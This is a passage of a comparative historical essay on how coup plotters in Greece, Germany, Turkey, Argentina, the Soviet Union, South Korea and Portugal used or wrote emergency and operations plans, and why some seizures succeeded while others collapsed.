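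Troops and armoured units surrounded Constantine first at Tatoi and then at the defence ministry. After some hesitation he accepted a new government, which gave the plotters an appointment from the lawful head of state. He managed to get a civilian prosecutor, Konstantinos Kollias, appointed as prime minister instead of Spandidakis, who became deputy prime minister and minister of defence. That evening Constantine told the American ambassador, Phillips Talbot, that neither he nor his generals controlled the army, and he called the plotters "incredibly stupid ultra-rightwing bastards".

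Outsiders found it hard to tell what kind of coup it was. *Time* magazine called it "The palace coup" on its cover. Talbot guessed on the first day that a small army group had acted without the high command. By that night he reported that real power lay with the military, adding, "Question is which military." Two days later he wrote that his staff had been close to rude in cross-examining Spandidakis and others about whether the proper commanders really controlled the army.

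### Germany: what Valkyrie was for

Valkyrie began in the winter of 1941–42 as a plan for finding soldiers. Germany's Home Army trained recruits, supplied replacements to the front and ran the country's military districts. After heavy losses in the east, its staff worked out how to turn training units into fighting units at short notice. By the summer of 1943 General Friedrich Olbricht, who ran the office responsible, had extended the plan to emergencies inside Germany, such as an uprising by the millions of foreign forced labourers and prisoners of war. Hitler had approved the plan, so officers could work on it openly.

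Olbricht was also a conspirator. In the autumn of 1943 Stauffenberg and another staff officer, Colonel Henning von Tresckow, adapted the plan for use after Hitler's assassination. They left the official version in place and wrote additional orders to send on the day. These would announce that Hitler was dead, that a clique of party leaders far from the front was trying to seize power, and that the army was therefore imposing martial law. Military district commanders would take over executive power and arrest senior Nazi party and SS officials.

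The conspirators could thus move troops against the government without asking them to rebel. A lieutenant who arrested an SS general under these orders would have thought he was putting down a coup. But the story depended on Hitler's death, which the planners could not bring about by drafting orders.

The other weak point was Fromm, the commander of the Home Army, who was the only person apart from Hitler with the right to put Valkyrie into effect. He seems to have guessed that something was going on, and he neither joined nor reported it. In the summer of 1944 Stauffenberg became his chief of staff, which gave the conspirators access to Hitler's military conferences and put one of them in the office that normally issued Home Army orders. If Fromm refused to act, the conspirators planned to replace him with General Erich Hoepner, whom Hitler had thrown out of the army in 1942. Field Marshal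 Erwin von Witzleben, who was to take over the whole armed forces, had held no command for two years. Both men had high ranks, but their authority on the day would come only from the conspirators.

A false start on 15 July shows how much the official plan protected the plotters. Olbricht expected Stauffenberg to set off a bomb at Hitler's headquarters that day, so he alerted troops around Berlin in advance. When Stauffenberg did not set it off, Olbricht called the troops back and said the alert had been an exercise. The excuse worked, though it would hardly have worked for a group of officers with a plan of their own. But his superiors were annoyed, and he could not expect to use it again.

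### Why Valkyrie collapsed

Five days later, that experience made the conspirators slow to act. The bomb exploded at about 12:40 p.m. on 20 July. Stauffenberg had already left the room, and he flew back to Berlin convinced that Hitler was dead. Olbricht had received an unclear telephone message and waited. The Valkyrie orders didn't start going out until about 4 p.m., more than three hours after the explosion.

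Olbricht then asked Fromm to authorise what Fromm's own staff had started. Fromm telephoned Hitler's headquarters, where Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel told him that Hitler was alive and only slightly hurt. Fromm refused, and when he tried to arrest the conspirators they locked him up and replaced him with Hoepner. Some of the orders still went out in Fromm's name.

For a while the plan worked. The guard battalion in Berlin sealed off the government quarter, and tanks from a training school moved into the city. In Vienna, officers detained leading party and SS men. In Paris, the military commander, General Carl-Heinrich von Stülpnagel, had more than a thousand SS and security service men arrested. Stülpnagel belonged to the conspiracy and already commanded the troops he used, so his success is better evidence of his own authority than of the power of the orders from Berlin.

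The conspirators had hoped to cut off Hitler's headquarters, but they succeeded only briefly and in part. Keitel and others telephoned the district commanders to say that the orders from Berlin were invalid. The conspirators' messages were long and secret, so the teleprinter operators needed hours to encode and send them all. At about half past six the radio announced that Hitler had survived, and some district headquarters heard this before they had read the orders saying he was dead.

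Major Otto Ernst Remer, who commanded the guard battalion, had obeyed the order to seal off the ministries. He then went to see Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, whom he was supposed to help arrest. Goebbels put him through to Hitler by telephone. Remer recognised the voice, accepted Hitler's order to crush the revolt, and turned his battalion against the conspirators. Late that evening officers inside the Home Army's headquarters also moved against them and freed Fromm, who had Stauffenberg, Olbricht and two others shot soon after midnight.

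Fromm's refusal hurt the coup, but his agreement might not have saved it. Once Hitler was giving orders by telephone, a district commander would have had a good reason to disobey even an order that Fromm had really signed. Orbach notes that both sides expected soldiers to stay loyal to Hitler while he lived. This suggests that the coup failed mainly because the assassination failed, and that the missing signature made it collapse faster.

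### What made the difference

The Greek orders also relied on a false claim that the King had approved them, but Greek officers had less reason to doubt it. By the spring of 1967, rumours of a generals' coup with palace backing were widespread, and the King had discussed the possibility with the American ambassador. An officer ordered to activate Prometheus was seeing roughly what he had expected.

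Some invented odds illustrate how much this may have helped. Suppose an officer thinks a coup by the generals is five times as likely as one by a group of colonels. If either coup would have produced the same order, receiving it doesn't change those odds, so he will put the chance that the generals are behind it at 5/6, or 83 per cent. The colonels could pass as the high command largely because the high command had been about to do the same thing.

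The German orders were much harder to believe. Few officers expected to hear that Hitler was dead, and they could not have told from an announcement from Berlin whether the conspirators were right or mistaken. A telephone call could settle the question, and several people made one. In Athens, King Constantine's denial would have counted most, but he was surrounded by tanks, and by the end of the day he had sworn in the new government. If he had got through to III Corps before Spandidakis did, Vidalis would have had to choose between the King's own word and the army chief's report of it.

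The generals' preparations also gave the colonels cover, because people could attribute rumours of a coup to the generals and had little reason to look for a second plot. As Klarevas relates, the CIA had sent fifteen reports on the colonels' group since June 1965. Talbot wrote on 24 March 1967 that a plan for a dictatorship probably existed but that the army would not act without the King. In early April a conservative member of parliament told the deputy head of the American embassy that some colonels, friends of his, would soon stage a coup, but the embassy's political staff did not take the warning seriously.

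The colonels' plot had leaked repeatedly and still succeeded, which doesn't fit the exposure model in the previous section, where any leak is fatal. The model may still help to explain why they could keep their numbers down. Munn puts the officers actively involved at twelve to seventeen, with another forty to fifty who willingly followed orders. With the same invented 2 per cent risk per person, telling 15 people gives a 26 per cent chance of exposure, and telling 65 gives 73 per cent. If most of the second group learned of the coup only when an order arrived, the plotters had avoided a good deal of recruiting by using a familiar plan and a familiar sender.

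Control of the capital also mattered, and it had little to do with Prometheus. Pattakos already commanded the tanks, whereas the conspirators in Berlin relied for much of their force on men like Remer, who did not know he was part of a conspiracy. Only two cases, with so many differences between them, cannot show how much of the result was due to Spandidakis's change of sides, the tanks, the King's isolation or the long expectation of a coup.

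### Authority can change hands during a coup

The emergency plan supplied both factions with the design work, an innocent excuse, and units that already knew how to respond. Neither faction gained the right to activate it, and the plan could not keep troops obedient once someone with a better claim to their obedience had spoken to them.

A faction can use the state's emergency plan if it first gains control of someone with the authority to order it. Such a plan generally works only on that person's orders, although units under the plotters' own command may move without a valid order from the top. The Greek colonels lacked this authority at two in the morning, but they used their own troops to capture a man who had it, and within hours they were using his authority to control other units. The belief that only commanders can reuse emergency plans wrongly assumes that a faction that starts without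 authority cannot acquire it during the coup.

The Greek army chief, Spandidakis, did not order the seizure and woke to find it under way. The plan worked across the country only after he joined, which could be taken to support the original view, and both cases suggest that a plan is far more effective with a recognised signature. But if his later consent makes this a commander's coup, then almost any faction that wins over a senior officer on the day also counts as a commander, and the claim no longer helps identify who can plan a coup.

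The King's attempt to overthrow the junta shows that a lawful position at the top is not always enough either. In May 1967 he had told Talbot that he might fly north, base himself with loyal units and broadcast to the nation that he was taking back command. He tried this on 13 December, but middle-ranking officers who supported the junta arrested several of the generals he was relying on. The attempt failed within a day, and he went into exile. Spandidakis backed him and lost his posts, but a court still sentenced him to life imprisonment in 1975 for his part in the April coup. The orders in December came from the head of state and his generals, but the junta's supporters held the positions through which those orders had to pass.

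Officers of about the rank of Papadopoulos and Stauffenberg usually write the emergency plans that generals sign, and they know which office sends the activation order and what it should look like. A faction with members on the right staff can therefore start with nearly everything its commander has on paper. A captain in a provincial garrison has no such access, so the old claim that a faction must begin from nothing is much closer to the truth for him.

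## What plans have commanders used when they led the seizure?

Unlike Papadopoulos and Stauffenberg, the head of a country's armed forces has the right to put an emergency plan into effect. Yet in four seizures ordered from the top, none of the groups simply signed an existing plan. All four wrote something new, and what they reused was mostly existing structures and laws, such as martial-law commands, army zones and emergency laws.

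| | Turkey, 1980 | Argentina, 1976 | Soviet Union, 1991 | South Korea, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gave the order** | The chief of the general staff and the service commanders | The commanders of the army, navy and air force | A committee that included the vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB | The president, through his defence minister |
| **What was new** | A plan called Operation Flag | An army plan with annexes, and rules for sharing power | Decrees and a public appeal | A proclamation, commanders' private notes, an extra investigation unit |
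| **What already existed** | Martial law in about twenty provinces | Army zones and control of the police for fighting guerrillas | An emergency law and earlier KGB drafts | The president's power to declare martial law |
| **Preparation** | About a year | Five or six months | About two weeks | Two days to more than a year, depending on the court |
| **Result** | Military rule until 1983 | Military rule until 1983 | Collapse on the third day | Martial law lifted after six hours |

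### Turkey: a year of the general staff's time

In September 1979 General Kenan Evren, the chief of Turkey's general staff, asked a senior general, Haydar Saltık, to report on whether the armed forces should take power or only warn the politicians. Left- and right-wing gunmen were killing people daily, and the two main party leaders, Süleyman Demirel and Bülent Ecevit, could not agree on how to govern. Evren wanted the report handwritten, presumably so that no typist would see it. The commanders began with a written warning, which the president passed to the party leaders. In March 1980 Saltık reported again and recommended a coup.

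The generals first set a date in July, then dropped it when Demirel's government survived a vote in parliament. In late August they settled on 12 September. Evren could put the plan back in his safe and carry on with his normal work during the delay, whereas a faction that had already recruited thirty officers would have had to keep them all quiet for another two months.

Martial law also gave him unusually good cover. It had been in force in parts of the country since December 1978, at first in thirteen provinces and later in about twenty. Its commanders already had soldiers in the big cities and authority over the police there, so a lorry full of troops in Istanbul would not have seemed suspicious. Demirel later asked why the same commanders had failed to stop the killing before 12 September but managed it almost overnight afterwards. Some of his supporters suspected that they had let the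 disorder grow. The generals denied this, but much of the account of their planning comes from their own recollections, and they had good reason to present themselves as reluctant.

In Turkey's 1980 coup, soldiers detained the party leaders before dawn, and hardly anyone resisted. The first radio communiqué announced that the armed forces had acted "within the chain of command and by order". Most adults would have understood the phrase, because Turks distinguish coups inside the chain of command from coups outside it. The officers who seized power in 1960 had acted outside the chain and arrested the chief of the general staff. Colonel Talat Aydemir attempted coups outside the chain in 1962 and 1963, failed both times, and was hanged. In 2016 the prime minister said on television that the troops on the streets were acting outside the chain of command.

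The phrase made it clear to every garrison that no rival order was coming from above, which solved the coordination problem before most officers were awake. The generals may also have acted partly to prevent a coup by lower-ranking officers. Saltık had warned in March that these officers might act on their own if the commanders kept waiting.

The generals' command authority was ineffective only when they had to deal with civilians. They allowed three parties to compete in the 1983 election, and the one they favoured came last.

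### Argentina: a new plan on an old map

Argentina's commanders used a full planning staff to prepare their coup. By late 1975, President Isabel Perón's government was losing control of inflation and of a violent conflict with left-wing guerrillas. Officers from the three services began to work out together how to replace her. The army's part of the plan, dated February 1976, was titled "Army Plan (Contributing to the National Security Plan)", which would have looked routine to anyone who saw only the cover. Its annexes covered intelligence and the detention of people the army considered dangerous, among other matters.

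The commanders could not have relied on an older emergency plan, because none dealt with their main difficulty, which was joining three separate chains of command. Lieutenant General Jorge Videla commanded only the army. He had no authority over the navy under Admiral Emilio Massera or the air force under Brigadier Orlando Agosti, so the services had to negotiate. They agreed in advance to divide the ministries and provinces among themselves, and they had the new regime's founding documents ready to publish on the day.

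The staff had to write a new plan for taking power, but they already had an organisation to carry it out. In 1975 the constitutional government had ordered the army to destroy the guerrillas, first in the province of Tucumán and from October across the whole country, and the army gained control of the police for this purpose. The army's orders divided the country into zones, using boundaries from a 1972 internal-security plan. When the coup came, each general already had a territory, troops in it and a lawful reason to be arresting people there.

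This preparation was hardly secret. In December 1975 some air force officers rebelled and called on Videla to take over. He declined, then gave a Christmas Eve speech that many Argentines heard as a ninety-day ultimatum to the government. On 23 March an evening newspaper announced on its front page that the end was imminent. A leak would have ruined a coup by a group of majors, but it made little difference here because the commanders who would normally have arrested plotters were leading the coup.

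Shortly after midnight Perón left the presidential palace by helicopter. The crew landed at the military part of the city's airport, claiming a technical fault, and officers there told her that she was under arrest. No significant unit resisted. The regime that followed made thousands of prisoners disappear. An official commission later documented almost 9,000 cases, and human rights groups put the number as high as 30,000. The plan had hidden the rivalry between the services without resolving it, and that rivalry continued after the coup. The regime gave way to an elected government after losing the Falklands War.

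### The Soviet Union: every post and no plan

The men who launched the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev held nearly every senior security post in the Soviet state. Their eight-man committee included Vice-President Gennady Yanayev, the defence minister Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the KGB head Vladimir Kryuchkov and the interior minister. They wanted to stop a treaty, due to be signed on 20 August, that would have moved much of Moscow's power to the republics.

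A law of April 1990 already set out how a state of emergency should work, and that December Kryuchkov had told KGB officers to draft emergency measures. Members of the committee later said that Gorbachev had commissioned plans for emergency rule, though he denied ever agreeing to use them in this way. Kryuchkov began preparing the seizure itself only in early August, when he asked two of his officers and Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroops, to assess its prospects. They advised against an emergency for the time being. In mid-August he told them to prepare the documents anyway, because after the 20th it would be too late.

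Their plan depended on Gorbachev's consent. On 18 August a delegation flew to his holiday residence in Crimea and asked him either to declare the emergency or to hand over his powers temporarily. He refused both. The committee kept him there with his telephones cut off and announced that he was ill, and Yanayev, after some hesitation, signed a decree making himself acting president. In one respect Yazov was now in the same position as Olbricht in 1944. He ran the army from day to day, but Gorbachev, the commander-in-chief, had not authorized the operation.

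At first this hardly mattered. On the morning of the 19th, tanks and armoured vehicles from two divisions near Moscow drove into the city because the defence minister had ordered them to. Many crews had no clear idea what to do next. KGB special forces had surrounded the country house where Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, was staying, but nobody ordered them to detain him. He drove to the Russian parliament and denounced the committee from the top of a tank, and a few tank crews placed themselves under his command.

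On 20 August the committee's generals discussed storming the parliament, where tens of thousands of people had gathered outside. Grachev stalled. Officers in the KGB unit that was to lead the assault did not want to go. They remembered Tbilisi in 1989 and Vilnius in January 1991, where soldiers had killed civilians and political leaders had then denied giving the order. Three young men died that night after a clash between protesters and armoured vehicles in an underpass. In the morning Yazov ordered the troops out of Moscow.

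This sequence fits Orbach's point that the leaders had become almost certain the troops would not obey, but disobedience was not the only problem. An officer who suspects that his superiors will disown him wants a clear order from somebody who accepts responsibility for it, and nobody on the committee was keen to give one.

### South Korea: martial law announced on television

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in a live broadcast and sent troops to the National Assembly, where his opponents had a majority. This was a self-coup because he already held office, and the judges who first convicted his prime minister called it one, according to 한 (2026), in *[12·3 계엄 2년] '내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열…한덕수는 파기환송*. But his orders went down the military chain of command, through the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to the generals, and the attempt drew directly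 on a lawful emergency procedure.

To declare martial law lawfully, the president needs a war or a comparable emergency, a real discussion in the Cabinet, and a written declaration signed by the prime minister and the relevant ministers. He must announce when and where martial law applies and who commands it, and notify the Assembly at once so that it can exercise its right to demand an end to martial law. Yoon skipped nearly all of this. The trial court found that he never formally notified the Assembly, according to extracts from the judgment in 오마이뉴스's *[12.3 내란의 재구성] 윤석열 1심 판결문 대해부*, from the news site OhmyNews. Five ministers objected when officials asked them to sign after the broadcast. The Supreme Court later found that the Cabinet meeting before the broadcast had been little more than a formality, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's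 martial law case* reports.

Yoon's martial-law command then issued a proclamation that suspended political activities, put the media under its control and allowed arrests without warrants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026). Martial law does not entitle a president to shut the Assembly. In January 2025 Yoon's lawyers told the Constitutional Court that Kim had copied the clause about political activities from an old proclamation, written when presidents could still dissolve parliament. Kim's lawyers denied that he had made a mistake. If Yoon's side was right, this is a small example of the risk of reusing a document whose legal basis has disappeared. But the explanation also suited Yoon, because it presented the ban on parliament as a clerical error.

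#### How long did they prepare?

Three panels of trial judges have disagreed about when Yoon's preparations for martial law began. The panel that sentenced him to life imprisonment thought that he had made up his mind by about 1 December, two days before he declared it. The panel that tried him over military drone flights to Pyongyang found that he had been preparing that operation since September 2024 to create grounds for martial law. A third, which convicted a former justice minister, traced the preparations back to 2023. 경향신문's *박성재 재판에서 처음 인정된 ‘노상원 수첩’…법원의 계엄 준비 시점 판단 점점 빨라져*, from the daily Kyunghyang Shinmun, compares the three rulings.

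The earliest date rests largely on the notebook of Noh Sang-won, a former head of military intelligence. Police found it on a desk in his mother's home. The panel in Yoon's case thought it too crude to rely on and impossible to date, and doubted that anyone would leave damning evidence where investigators could easily find it, as 세계일보's *부정된 '노상원 수첩'…"장기독재 위해 준비된 계엄" 논리 깨져* explains. The panel in the justice minister's case believed it because phrases such as "enter Yeouido" (the part of Seoul where the Assembly sits) matched what the troops later did.

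That match is weak evidence by itself, because Noh said he wrote the notes after martial law, and notes written then would match too. The entries about things that never happened, such as halving the number of lawmakers and letting presidents serve more terms, are harder to explain as a record of events. They look more like a plan, or at least a wish, though they don't show that Yoon had seen the notes.

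The panels were also answering partly different questions, since a president can complain about parliament for a year and look for a pretext for three months before deciding in a weekend. According to 오마이뉴스's *내란은 인정됐지만, 여전히 '왜 했는지' 모른다*, even the judges who chose 1 December accepted that Yoon had hinted at emergency powers when he met three commanders on 1 October. They also accepted that at a dinner on 9 November the group had roughly checked how ready the commanders' units were to deploy.

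#### Who did the planning?

Press accounts of the judgments describe dinners, private notes and discreet visits, but no staff planning the whole seizure. Yeo In-hyung, the head of military counterintelligence, kept notes about arresting fourteen prominent people, where to hold them, and seizing the election commission's servers. Lee Jin-woo, who commanded the troops that defend Seoul, wrote a note on 2 December about using a counter-terrorism unit to seal off the Assembly. According to *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년* (최, 2026), the judges found insufficient evidence that the army's chief of staff, Park An-su, had taken part in planning, although Yoon made him martial-law commander on the night of the seizure.

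Noh held no official post. He visited the defence minister's residence about twenty times between September and December, in a car driven by the minister's secretary so that the guards would not check him. Noh and the minister planned an extra investigation unit within the martial-law command to look for evidence of election fraud. Noh met the unit's supposed chief and deputy at a hamburger restaurant about six hours before the broadcast. A court later acquitted the chief and deputy because it found that they were leaders in name only and did not know the unit's purpose.

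A president and a defence minister thus planned much as a faction does. They had thousands of staff officers who could have done the work better, but using them would have meant telling them about an unlawful task.

#### Who obeyed?

Orders that looked ordinary worked well. The police closed the Assembly to everyone, including lawmakers, after the police chief had seen the proclamation and Park had asked him to block access. Brigade commanders sent soldiers to election offices. One of them, Kim Jeong-geun, had been told to guard the election commission's servers so that nobody could remove them, which sounds like a normal security job. *계엄 전 '햄버거집 회동' 고급 장교 8명, 1심서 전원 무죄* (최, 2026) reports that the judges thought he may well have believed an urgent order from above was lawful. They acquitted him and seven other senior officers, including the two from the hamburger restaurant meeting.

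Officers became less willing to obey as their orders became clearer. The indictment alleged that Yoon told one general to "drag out" politicians and another to "quickly get inside" the Assembly, according to CNA's *South Korea ex-commanders jailed up to 18 years over martial law*. Lee passed on an instruction to remove lawmakers but had told his men to go unarmed. Park refused to let the special forces use tasers and blank rounds. Jeong Seong-woo, a counterintelligence officer, asked his command's lawyers whether his orders were legal and objected to his superior several times. He told the soldiers he sent out not to enter the building, and later called them back.

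Other officers went much further. Kim Hyun-tae was sentenced to twelve years in prison for helping seal off the Assembly. The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026) reports that prosecutors accused him of leading special forces who broke the Assembly's windows and cut off its power. But the judges who sentenced Lee thought direct violence did not break out because citizens resisted and the commanders and soldiers on the scene carried out their tasks half-heartedly.

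Meanwhile, lawmakers pushed past the soldiers and police or climbed the fence. Within two and a half hours of the declaration, the Assembly had voted to end martial law, and the troops began to withdraw. The procedure Yoon had used to make his orders look lawful also let the Assembly cancel them lawfully. In terms of Singh's theory, the vote gave every officer the same public reason to stop, and each could assume that the others had seen it.

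#### What have the courts found so far?

Yoon's trial judges held that a president commits insurrection if he uses martial law to achieve something that even martial law does not permit, and that sending troops to paralyse the Assembly met that test. They did not treat the declaration of martial law itself as a crime. Partly because no date had been set for withdrawing the soldiers, they inferred that the paralysis could have lasted a long time, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol sentenced to life for leading insurrection*. Yoon denies the charge, arguing that a one-day blockade cannot count as disabling parliament and that he had neither the means nor any reason to keep it up. 홍 (2026), in *그날 이후 '법정의 시간', 어디까지 왔나[계엄 2년⑤]*, gives 26 January 2027 as the date of the appeal ruling.

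In November 2026 the Supreme Court held for the first time that the events of 3 December were an insurrection. In the same ruling it overturned part of the conviction of Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister, and sent his case back for a new hearing. The majority said prosecutors must strictly prove that a defendant meant to subvert the constitution at the time of each separate act.

That approach matters in a coup that uses the chain of command, because most of the people who pass on its orders have not joined a plot. The lower courts have decided guilt case by case. Five senior commanders were sentenced to between nine and eighteen years in September 2026. Park, who received ten years, argued that the defence minister had forced him to act by mentioning the crime of insubordination. The judges replied that he was head of the army, knew there was no war or comparable emergency, and could have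 told the president so, as 세계일보's *여인형 징역 18년·이진우 15년… ‘계엄 가담’ 軍지휘부 중형* reports. The eight officers acquitted in October ranked below these commanders, and the judges were not convinced that they had known the purpose of their orders.

On 4 December 2026 an appeal court upheld the finding that Yoon had sent drones over North Korea to create conditions for martial law. It cut his sentence in that case from thirty years to twenty-three, and his lawyers said they would appeal again, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon’s jail sentence in North Korea drone case*. If the finding stands, at least one part of the preparation started well before 1 December. But the court took a narrower view of the damage than the prosecution did, and Shin and Lee write in *Court cuts Yoon’s sentence to 23 years in case over alleged plot* that it found insufficient grounds for concluding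 that the flights had put South Korean lives at risk.

### Would better plans have saved the two failures?

Both failures partly support the claim that chain-of-command coups need little planning. The Soviet committee and Yoon each had soldiers outside parliament within hours of announcing that they were in charge. They had recruited very few people, and many of the officers who moved the troops did not know a seizure was under way.

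Neither group got control of the building. An order to take it has to pass through several people, and each of them can refuse it, soften it or carry it out slowly. Suppose there are four links between the leader and the soldiers at the door, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of passing the order on intact. The order then arrives intact about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). If the chance at each link falls to 70 per cent, it arrives intact 24 per cent of the time. Both starting figures are invented, and real officers watch one another, so one refusal can quickly produce more. But the calculation shows how a chain of command can be very good at moving troops into a capital and poor at making them drag out the people inside the building. Almost everyone will pass on a routine order to move troops, but fewer will pass on an order to remove people by force.

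Better planning would still have closed some obvious gaps. The Soviet committee might have detained Yeltsin before he reached the parliament, since special forces were already outside his house. Its failure to do so looks more like a lack of nerve than of planning, although with a plan agreed in advance, no one might have had to make the decision that morning. Yoon's plan left little room for error once lawmakers decided to get into the chamber. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that his trial judges said the plan was not highly sophisticated. They cited this and his efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force as reasons for choosing life imprisonment over the death penalty.

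Filling those gaps, however, would have required telling more colonels in advance that their task was to stop parliament from voting, and Jeong's request for legal advice suggests that some of them would have questioned whether this was legal. The Turkish and Argentine commanders faced less of this difficulty because the leaders of every service were already in the plot and had little to fear from a staff officer who disapproved.

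Evren could spend a year planning because the other commanders agreed with him, and with their agreement even a rather poor plan would probably have succeeded. Kryuchkov and Yoon had to work quickly or in small groups because they could not count on the institutions beneath them. If this is right, their thin preparation resulted partly from the same weakness that defeated them, and a better plan would not have fixed it. These four cases therefore do not show that a year of planning makes a coup succeed and two weeks makes it fail.

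## How have factions planned without a state plan?

Most factions have no member on the staff that keeps the state's emergency plans, so they cannot use those plans as the Greek colonels and the German conspirators did. The captains who overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in April 1974 wrote their own operations order and succeeded. The officers who attempted a coup in Turkey in 2016 also had a plan, but they started early because they feared arrest, and they failed. In Ghana in 1979, rank-and-file soldiers overthrew the government in a day with hardly any plan. In Brazil in 2022, the circle around a sitting president drafted a full set of documents but never moved any troops.

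In both Portugal and Ghana, a rising had failed only weeks before the successful coup. Each country's two attempts involved the same army, the same government and many of the same rebels, which makes it easier to see how much the planning mattered.

### Portugal: from one regiment to an operations order

By 1973 Portugal had been fighting independence movements in its African colonies for more than a decade, and its army was short of career officers. In July the government of Marcello Caetano let conscript officers become career officers after a shortened course, which meant some of them would overtake captains who had studied for four years. The captains began meeting to protest. *O 25 de Abril de 1974 e a PIDE/DGS* (Pimentel, 2024) gives the attendance at each meeting. In September 136 officers came. In November a lieutenant colonel told 45 of them that only a coup would work, but in December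 only 11 officers voted for one, while 173 voted to stay within the law. On 5 March 1974, 197 officers met at Cascais, near Lisbon, and gave their leaders a vote of confidence to prepare a coup.

Ten days later the government dismissed the two generals the movement had chosen as figureheads, Francisco Costa Gomes and António de Spínola. Before dawn on 16 March, captains at Caldas da Rainha took over their infantry regiment and set off for Lisbon. No other unit joined them. The cavalry school at Santarém had declined because its tank ammunition was in a depot tens of kilometres away. Near the capital, two majors warned the column that a large government force was waiting, and it returned to barracks and surrendered.

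Why the regiment left so early is still disputed. *O Movimento dos Capitães, o MFA e o 25 de Abril*, a dissertation by a different Carvalho from the coup's main planner, points to the dismissals, the transfer of leading captains to distant posts, and an attempt by Spínola's supporters to take over the movement. Pimentel also mentions the opposite theory, that somebody wanted Spínola's supporters out of the way.

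On 24 March the movement's committee asked Major Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho to write a proper plan. The plan took him three weeks and filled 26 sheets of A4, according to the University of Coimbra's *The Plan That Changed Everything*. Garcia dos Santos, who handled communications, later called it "a classic operation". Any of these officers might have written such an order in Africa, where years of war had given them plenty of practice.

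Unlike the March rising, the new plan used troops from fourteen units, according to Carvalho's list, and gave them separate objectives under a single command post. The plotters could now talk to their own units securely and listen to ministers' telephone calls. This time they also had a political programme, which they negotiated with the two generals until the last few days before the coup. It promised a junta, a provisional civilian government and elections to a constituent assembly within a year.

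Some of Otelo's colleagues wanted to gather a large force at a training area and demand that the government resign. Otelo thought this would give the government time to organise and might bring in Spanish or NATO troops, so he planned instead to take the main state buildings and broadcasters in Lisbon overnight.

#### How did so many people keep the date secret?

At the 2 per cent leak rate used in the earlier exposure calculation, a plot involving 197 people would have a 98 per cent chance of being exposed. This plot did leak in January 1974, when the political police, the DGS, overheard a colonel hinting on the telephone that a coup was coming. But the DGS's head of intelligence had opposed spying on soldiers, who were his agency's partners in the African wars, and he later complained that the government had diverted the DGS towards a rumoured coup by far-right generals. According to Pimentel,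 he warned a junior minister about unusual activity at Santarém on the afternoon of 24 April, and the minister did nothing.

The government therefore knew that many officers were plotting but never learned the date. The failed rising in March helped to keep it from finding out. Notícias ao Minuto's *25th of April. The odds of the coup and why the 25th* reprints an account in which Otelo said that the regime took the rising for a manoeuvre by Spínola and thought it had beaten him. The plotters became much more careful. They were also in a hurry, because Otelo expected the police to start questioning his imprisoned comrades seriously after their usual arrests before May Day.

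#### What went wrong on the day?

The troops moved in the early hours of 25 April, and Caetano surrendered that evening. Not everything went to plan. Sul Informação reports last-minute withdrawals and a military column that stopped at a red light. The plan left the DGS headquarters for later, which Carvalho thinks plausible because its agents had only light weapons. But the agents fired on a crowd outside and killed four people, so a better plan might have saved lives.

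The outcome of several dangerous moments depended on people whom no plan could control. A brigadier ordered tank crews to fire on the rebels from Santarém, but they did not. The navy ordered a frigate in the river to do the same, but a lieutenant refused, with the crew's support. This was partly the result of earlier persuasion. On 13 March, 130 naval officers had met and declared "active neutrality" towards any coming military movement, according to the Centro de Documentação 25 de Abril.

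The planners disagreed about their chances. Otelo told a colleague he put the chance of success at 80 per cent. Vítor Crespo, the navy's representative at the command post, thought they would probably fail and had moved his family to a friend's house.

The captains had won without command authority, but they still needed a general at the end. Caetano surrendered to Spínola, who telephoned Otelo for permission to accept. Within hours Spínola was promising promotions to the officers from the March rising, and the men at the command post told him he could not promote anybody. The captains had just given much of the command authority to a general who disagreed with them about the colonies.

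### Turkey: a plan that started six hours early

On the evening of 15 July 2016, Turkish soldiers blocked the Bosphorus bridges in Istanbul and jets flew low over Ankara. A group calling itself the Peace at Home Council announced that it had taken power. By morning the coup had failed. DW's *Main coup trial begins in Turkey* gives the night's death toll as nearly 250. The government blames followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher who lived in the United States and denied any involvement until his death in 2024.

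Most of the evidence about the planning comes from prosecutors, and much of it reached the public through newspapers close to the government. Prosecutors place the main planning meetings at a villa in Ankara about a week before the attempt, although an operation involving so many bases probably took longer to prepare. The number of people who knew is even harder to establish. Benli reports in *30 civilians among directors of coup attempt at key air base* that the indictment over the plotters' headquarters at Akıncı air base covered 481 suspects. But many soldiers in the coup trials said they had thought they were in an exercise or responding to a terrorist attack, so a list of suspects is a poor guide to who knew about the plot.

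The plotters had many senior officers on their side, but not the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar. By 20 July the authorities had charged 99 generals and admirals, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Turkey formally charges 99 generals, admirals for coup attempt* (2016). General Evren held Akar's post in 1980, so he could send the order for his coup to every garrison.

The attempt was due to begin at 3 a.m. on 16 July. The afternoon before, a pilot warned the intelligence service that officers planned to abduct its chief, Hakan Fidan, and Fidan went to see Akar at the general staff. The indictment alleges that another general in the building, İlhan Talu, noticed the unannounced visit and telephoned a fellow plotter, Colonel Cemil Turhan. According to Daily Sabah (2017), a pro-government newspaper, Talu believed military prosecutors were coming to arrest the plotters that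 night. Turhan was holding a meeting about a list of appointments. He ended it by telling the participants that the coup had begun, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Recordings of Turkey’s coup night were burned by putschists*.

At about nine o'clock Major General Mehmet Dişli walked into Akar's office and, according to a summary of the indictment that Alaturka reprints, said, "Sir, the operation has begun." Akar told prosecutors that he had refused Dişli's invitation to take charge, after which officers handcuffed him and flew him to Akıncı. Hürriyet Daily News' *How a live broadcast with Akar was canceled* describes preparations for him to address the country from the base if he changed his mind. He didn't, and the prime minister appointed First Army commander Ümit Dündar to act in his place.

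The Greek colonels had also captured their army chief in 1967, but he was already preparing a coup himself, and Akar was not. To find out beforehand whether Akar would join them, the Turkish plotters would have had to ask him, and if he had said no, he would have known about the plot.

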